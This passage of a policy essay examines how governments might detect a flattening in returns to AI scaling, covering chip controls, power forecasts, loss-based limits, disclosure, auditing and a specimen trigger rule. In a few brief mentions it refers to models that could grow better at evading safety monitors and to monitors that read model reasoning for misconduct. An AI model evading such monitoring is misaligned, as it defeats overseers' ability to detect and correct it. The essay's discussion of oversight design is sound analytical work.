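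American controls on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, rest on the same assumption. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computation, both increase their computation fivefold a year, and a tenfold increase is worth 10 points on a capability index. The rival trails by 10 points, or about 17 months. If returns fell and a tenfold increase were worth only 5.7 points, the rival would still be 17 months behind but would trail by only 5.7 points, so the delay caused by the controls would matter less.

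Power and data-centre plans depend more on income. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, cites a forecast that data centres will account for a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies to 2030. A flat loss curve would not remove that demand if customers kept using finished models, though more of it might come from smaller sites serving users.

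| Policy | Loss flattens but capability rises | Capability flattens | Income flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation thresholds | Miss models that gain from later training or longer reasoning | Still cover the leaders, then followers that are no more dangerous | Little change until companies cut their training runs |
| Chip export controls | Still work, because reasoning also needs chips | Rivals catch up after a delay | Weak demand makes chips cheaper and harder to withhold |
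| Power and data centres | Demand shifts from training to serving users | Demand depends on how widely people use existing models | Demand falls short of the forecast |

### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues describe four ways AI could develop by 2030:

| Scenario | What leading systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with a lot of human help |
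| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, under high-level direction |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks while pursuing broad goals |

The OECD gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, because it and the experts it consulted thought the evidence could not rule out any of them. It offers the scenarios as a baseline for studying the effects of AI.

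The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and the stall it describes has not happened. METR's time horizons grew at least sevenfold between August 2025 and May 2026. If progress stalled today, AI would be roughly where the "slows" scenario puts it in 2030, at least on work that a program can check. If a government had used the four descriptions as triggers, the lowest would have been out of date within a year. Triggers that compare the pace of progress with a recent trend stay useful longer than triggers set at a fixed level of ability.

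The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes futures with a significant slowdown, but predicts that AI capabilities will keep increasing. Officials can use its scenarios to see what a policy would do in each future, but not to decide when to switch policies, which is the purpose of a trigger.

### Conditional proposals for fast progress

Nearly all the conditional commitments that people have proposed for AI are about progress being too fast. Several companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model shows a stated ability. A developer might promise to tighten its security before releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. One successful demonstration would meet that condition. But flattening is the absence of an expected improvement, so an official can establish it only from a series of results.

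In November 2026 Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow. The proposal usefully requires developers to write down beforehand what would let them pass each limit, which a rule about flattening also needs.

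In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would bring its models closer to any fixed limit on that loss. If Anthropic's tokenizer produced 30% more tokens from the same file, a limit of 0.70 for OpenAI would correspond to 0.54 for Anthropic. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

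凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's deeper objections. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

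The version with several measures is also better for detecting flattening, since loss alone was misleading about capability for two years. But two of Kaplan's extra measures assess danger rather than returns. A model could get much better at evading monitors while progress on everything else slowed down.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, show how easily a developer could game a limit on loss. A model that never writes the letter Z can be extremely capable. But because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as a start that later agreements could improve.

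They worry more about overhang, meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. Ivanov calculates from open-weight models that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, because later training would continue. Suppose capability normally rises 15 points a year and a limit cuts that to 7.8. After a year developers would be 7.2 points behind their old trend, but they would have kept finding better algorithms, so if the limit then ended, they could close much of the gap within months. Someone unaware of the limit would see progress halve and then leap, although the returns to scaling had not changed. A test for flattening must therefore exclude developers who are holding back on purpose.

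### Who holds the figures

Companies hold most of the figures a government would need, including the computation used to train each model, the loss they expected before training it, and how many customers switch to each new release.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little to change this. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that the "super intelligence" in its title is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of control:

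- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment,
- an internal team that checks those controls,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- a committee of the board that oversees the rest.

These layers concern safety controls, and none of them requires a company to report its loss, computation or revenue to the government. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Sam Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could serve that purpose, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the same day, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. The American government therefore promoted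 the construction most exposed to flattening returns without securing any of the figures that would help detect the flattening.

The US government has better access to the models themselves. The consultancy EY reports that in May 2026 several developers agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine models before release. The executive order that followed in June also relies on voluntary collaboration, according to Fortune (2026). With that access, officials could run the same tests at the same budget on every generation of models, without relying on companies' own scores. They still could not tell how much computation each gain had required.

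Companies have a reason to show slow progress to regulators, who may restrict them, and fast progress to investors, who may fund them. They would also have a reason to overstate their models' loss if flattening meant lighter safety duties, and to understate it if flattening meant losing a tax break or a grid connection. A government could weaken both incentives by attaching both consequences to the same measurement, so that a company faking a slowdown to escape safety duties would risk losing its grid connection. It could also require companies to give regulators the same figures they give investors, since misleading investors carries legal penalties.

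Three remedies come up most often, and each solves a different part of the problem.

Mandatory disclosure would give officials the companies' figures, which they could keep confidential to address Pachocki's concern about helping competitors. But a number that a company is legally required to report can still be meaningless, as the model without the letter Z illustrates.

A shared test set would make the companies' test losses comparable. Companies that obtained the text could train on it, so the body running the test would have to keep it secret and replace it from time to time. To keep results comparable over time, that body would have to run old models on each new text, as OpenAI did when it scored all 13 of its models on its current code, so developers would have to keep their old models available.

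Embedded evaluators have the best chance of catching deliberate distortion. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability emerges. If a short extra run made the loss fall sharply, the original figure was misleading. A legal right of access would be much stronger than an invitation, because a company can withdraw an invitation or withhold the results, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its most informative evidence in October.

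Even honest loss figures can't show whether returns to scaling are flattening without data on how much computation was used. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every workload with its chip-hours, and argue that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. They designed the log to verify a deliberate slowdown, but it would also help to detect an unplanned one. An error of 6% is small compared with the difference between fourfold and 2.5-fold annual growth in computation. Companies might instead label capability research as other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted.

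### A specimen rule

A government could combine these pieces into a rule like the one below. The numbers are illustrative.

1. When the rule takes effect, the national statistics office calculates the trend for each indicator from the previous two years and keeps that baseline fixed.
2. The office tracks three kinds of indicator at each frontier company. For pretraining, it compares the fall in loss with a forecast that the company filed under seal before the run. For capability, it uses the past year's gain on tests that models have not saturated, with a fixed budget per answer. For demand, it uses quarterly revenue growth, counted in doublings.
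3. An indicator signals when at least two companies fall below half of the baseline, or half of the forecast in the case of loss.
4. The capability indicator and at least one other must signal in the same quarter, and again in the next.
5. The government then opens a review of its computation thresholds, chip controls and power forecasts, and publishes the result within 90 days. No policy changes automatically, and safety duties stay in force during the review.
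6. A company that has slowed down on purpose, or has not filed its figures, does not count towards the two. The law fines companies that do not file.
7. If capability gains return to three-quarters of the baseline for two quarters, the government reconsiders anything it changed because of the review.
8. The rule expires after two years, or sooner if the tests saturate, unless the government adopts it again with a new baseline.

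The baseline stays fixed because a moving one would hide a gradual decline. If progress slowed by a tenth every year, it would never fall to half of its recent pace. The gap between the half and three-quarters thresholds keeps the government from reversing itself every time a reading crosses a single line. The sealed forecast lets officials distinguish a training run that fell short from one that the company had planned to keep small. A company that wanted its progress to look slow could file an inflated forecast, so officials would need to compare it with the one given to the company's board.

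Detecting a complete stop in progress would take nine months, six for the past year's gain to fall to half the baseline and three for the confirming quarter. If progress dropped to a quarter of its old pace, detection would take about 11 months. If it dropped to 60% of its old pace, the rule would never signal, because the yearly gain would stay above half the baseline.

False alarms should be rare if the indicators are independent. Suppose each one gives a false signal in 5% of quarters, and half of the joint false signals last into the next quarter. The rule would then trigger an unnecessary review in about 1% of years. That would rise to about 6% if at least one of the other two indicators also gave a false signal in 60% of the quarters when the capability indicator did.

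### The rule in November 2024 and in 2026

The rule would not have triggered a review in November 2024, because capability was rising fast. OpenAI's o1, already on sale in a preview version, scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May.

The loss indicator's result would have depended on how the rule was written. GPT-4.5's gains were consistent with the scaling laws, so OpenAI would probably have met a reasonable sealed forecast. A rule based on the change in loss over about a year would have signalled flattening at OpenAI, whose loss fell by only 0.006 between March 2023 and May 2024, but not at Anthropic, whose loss fell by 0.034 over a similar period. A window of under six months would have produced a signal for both companies, but the capability requirement would still have prevented a false alarm.

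This test makes the rule look better than it should. In November 2024, officials had newspaper reports and benchmarks on which models were already scoring near the maximum, but they did not have the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons or any published loss figures from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone designing the rule today also knows how 2024 turned out, just as Sahm knew about past recessions when she chose her formula.

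The readings for late 2026 are clearer, and neither indicator is close to signalling that returns are flattening. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the frontier has been gaining 16.6 points a year, so the rule's threshold would be 8.3. The top score among Anthropic's released models on the company's own index rose 38.9 points in the 21 months to November, or about 22 a year. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast as before.

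Demand is the borderline case. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an average of 102% a quarter. Growth of 47% in the next quarter is less than half that rate, so it would have counted as a signal. Measured in doublings, growth fell from 1.02 a quarter to 0.56, which is 55% of the earlier pace, so it would not have counted. If a rule specified only "half the previous growth", officials and companies would argue about which calculation to use. Under either calculation, one company alone could not have triggered a review.

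Neither date shows whether the rule would catch a real flattening. When growth in the speed of a single processor core dropped from 52% a year to 23% in 2003, the pace in doublings fell to 49% of what it had been. That is so close to half that noise would have determined whether the rule signalled, and it might not have done so until growth dropped to 12% in 2011. A threshold of two-thirds would have caught the 2003 slowdown but would give more false alarms. If the yearly capability gain varies by 3 points around a trend of 16.6, chance alone would push a reading below half the trend in about 0.3% of quarters, and below two-thirds in about 3%.

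### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

The right threshold depends on which mistake costs more, and the answer differs between safety rules and power stations.

Relaxing safety rules after a false alarm is a worse mistake than keeping them when they are no longer needed. Suppose that keeping unnecessary duties for a year does 1 unit of harm and dropping necessary ones does 50. Relaxing them is then worthwhile only if the probability of a real flattening is above 50/51, or about 98%. Someone who thinks the duties do little good might put the second harm at 5, which lowers the threshold to 83%. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of flattening, three independent alarms raised the probability only to 75%. On those figures, governments should never relax safety rules because of a flattening signal alone.

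Caputo warns that rules built on an assumption that later fails are ineffective, and that efforts to preserve a bottleneck such as computation can concentrate the industry and invite regulatory capture. These problems persist if a government never revises its rules. But they are mainly a reason to change what the rules measure rather than to regulate less. If pretraining flattened and capability kept rising, regulators would need to cover more developers and more methods. Caputo suggests tracking sources of progress, such as a new training technique, when there are too many companies to track individually. Another suggestion is to require developers to report when they train on sensitive data, such as specialised biology.

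Missing a flattening in returns to AI scaling leads to overbuilding of power infrastructure, while a false alarm leads to a shortage. Overbuilding may leave households paying for lines and plants that AI companies no longer want. However, other customers can use spare electricity, while a country that stops building needs years to catch up. Which risk matters more depends on local demand. A region with growing electricity use from vehicles and heating can absorb excess capacity much more easily than one where data centres are the only new customers.

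### Policies that work in every scenario

A government can often avoid basing its AI policy on a single forecast. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and recommends testing policies against all of them to find the resilient ones.

Suppose AI needs 2, 4, 8 or 12 extra gigawatts in the OECD paper's four scenarios. Each gigawatt costs £2 billion to build and is worth £5 billion if used and nothing if not. The government can build 12 gigawatts now, or build 2 and stop. Or it can build 4 now, spend £2 billion on land and grid connections, and add more later at £2.5 billion per gigawatt. The table gives the net benefit in billions of pounds. The last column shows the most each plan could lose compared with perfect foresight.

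| Plan | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest loss against foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 12 now | −14 | −4 | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| Build 2 and stop | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Build 4, prepare for more | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Perfect foresight | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | – |

Building in stages, like the cheap first steps in the Thames plan, does better than the other two plans if progress slows or continues. In every scenario, its result is within £6 billion of what perfect foresight would achieve. A government certain of acceleration would lose £6 billion by choosing it, so confidence in one scenario is a reason not to hedge. The example also leaves out the cost of waiting for late capacity, which would be highest if progress accelerated.

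Several other policies are useful in all four scenarios. Whether progress stalls or accelerates, governments will need officials who can test models themselves, a right of access to training records, and safety duties that depend on a model's measured abilities. These policies also give companies less reason to distort an indicator, because no benefit depends on a single reading.

The objection is that a policy acceptable in every future may be too weak for the one that arrives. Access rights and testing staff would not be enough if AI began to improve itself quickly, and they would not recover money already spent on unwanted plants. Some decisions also can't be hedged. If a government relaxed its chip controls because of a false sign of flattening, it could not take back the chips already exported, and a rival could use them for years. Chip controls therefore need a trigger more than the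 other policies do, and a confirmation period longer than two quarters.
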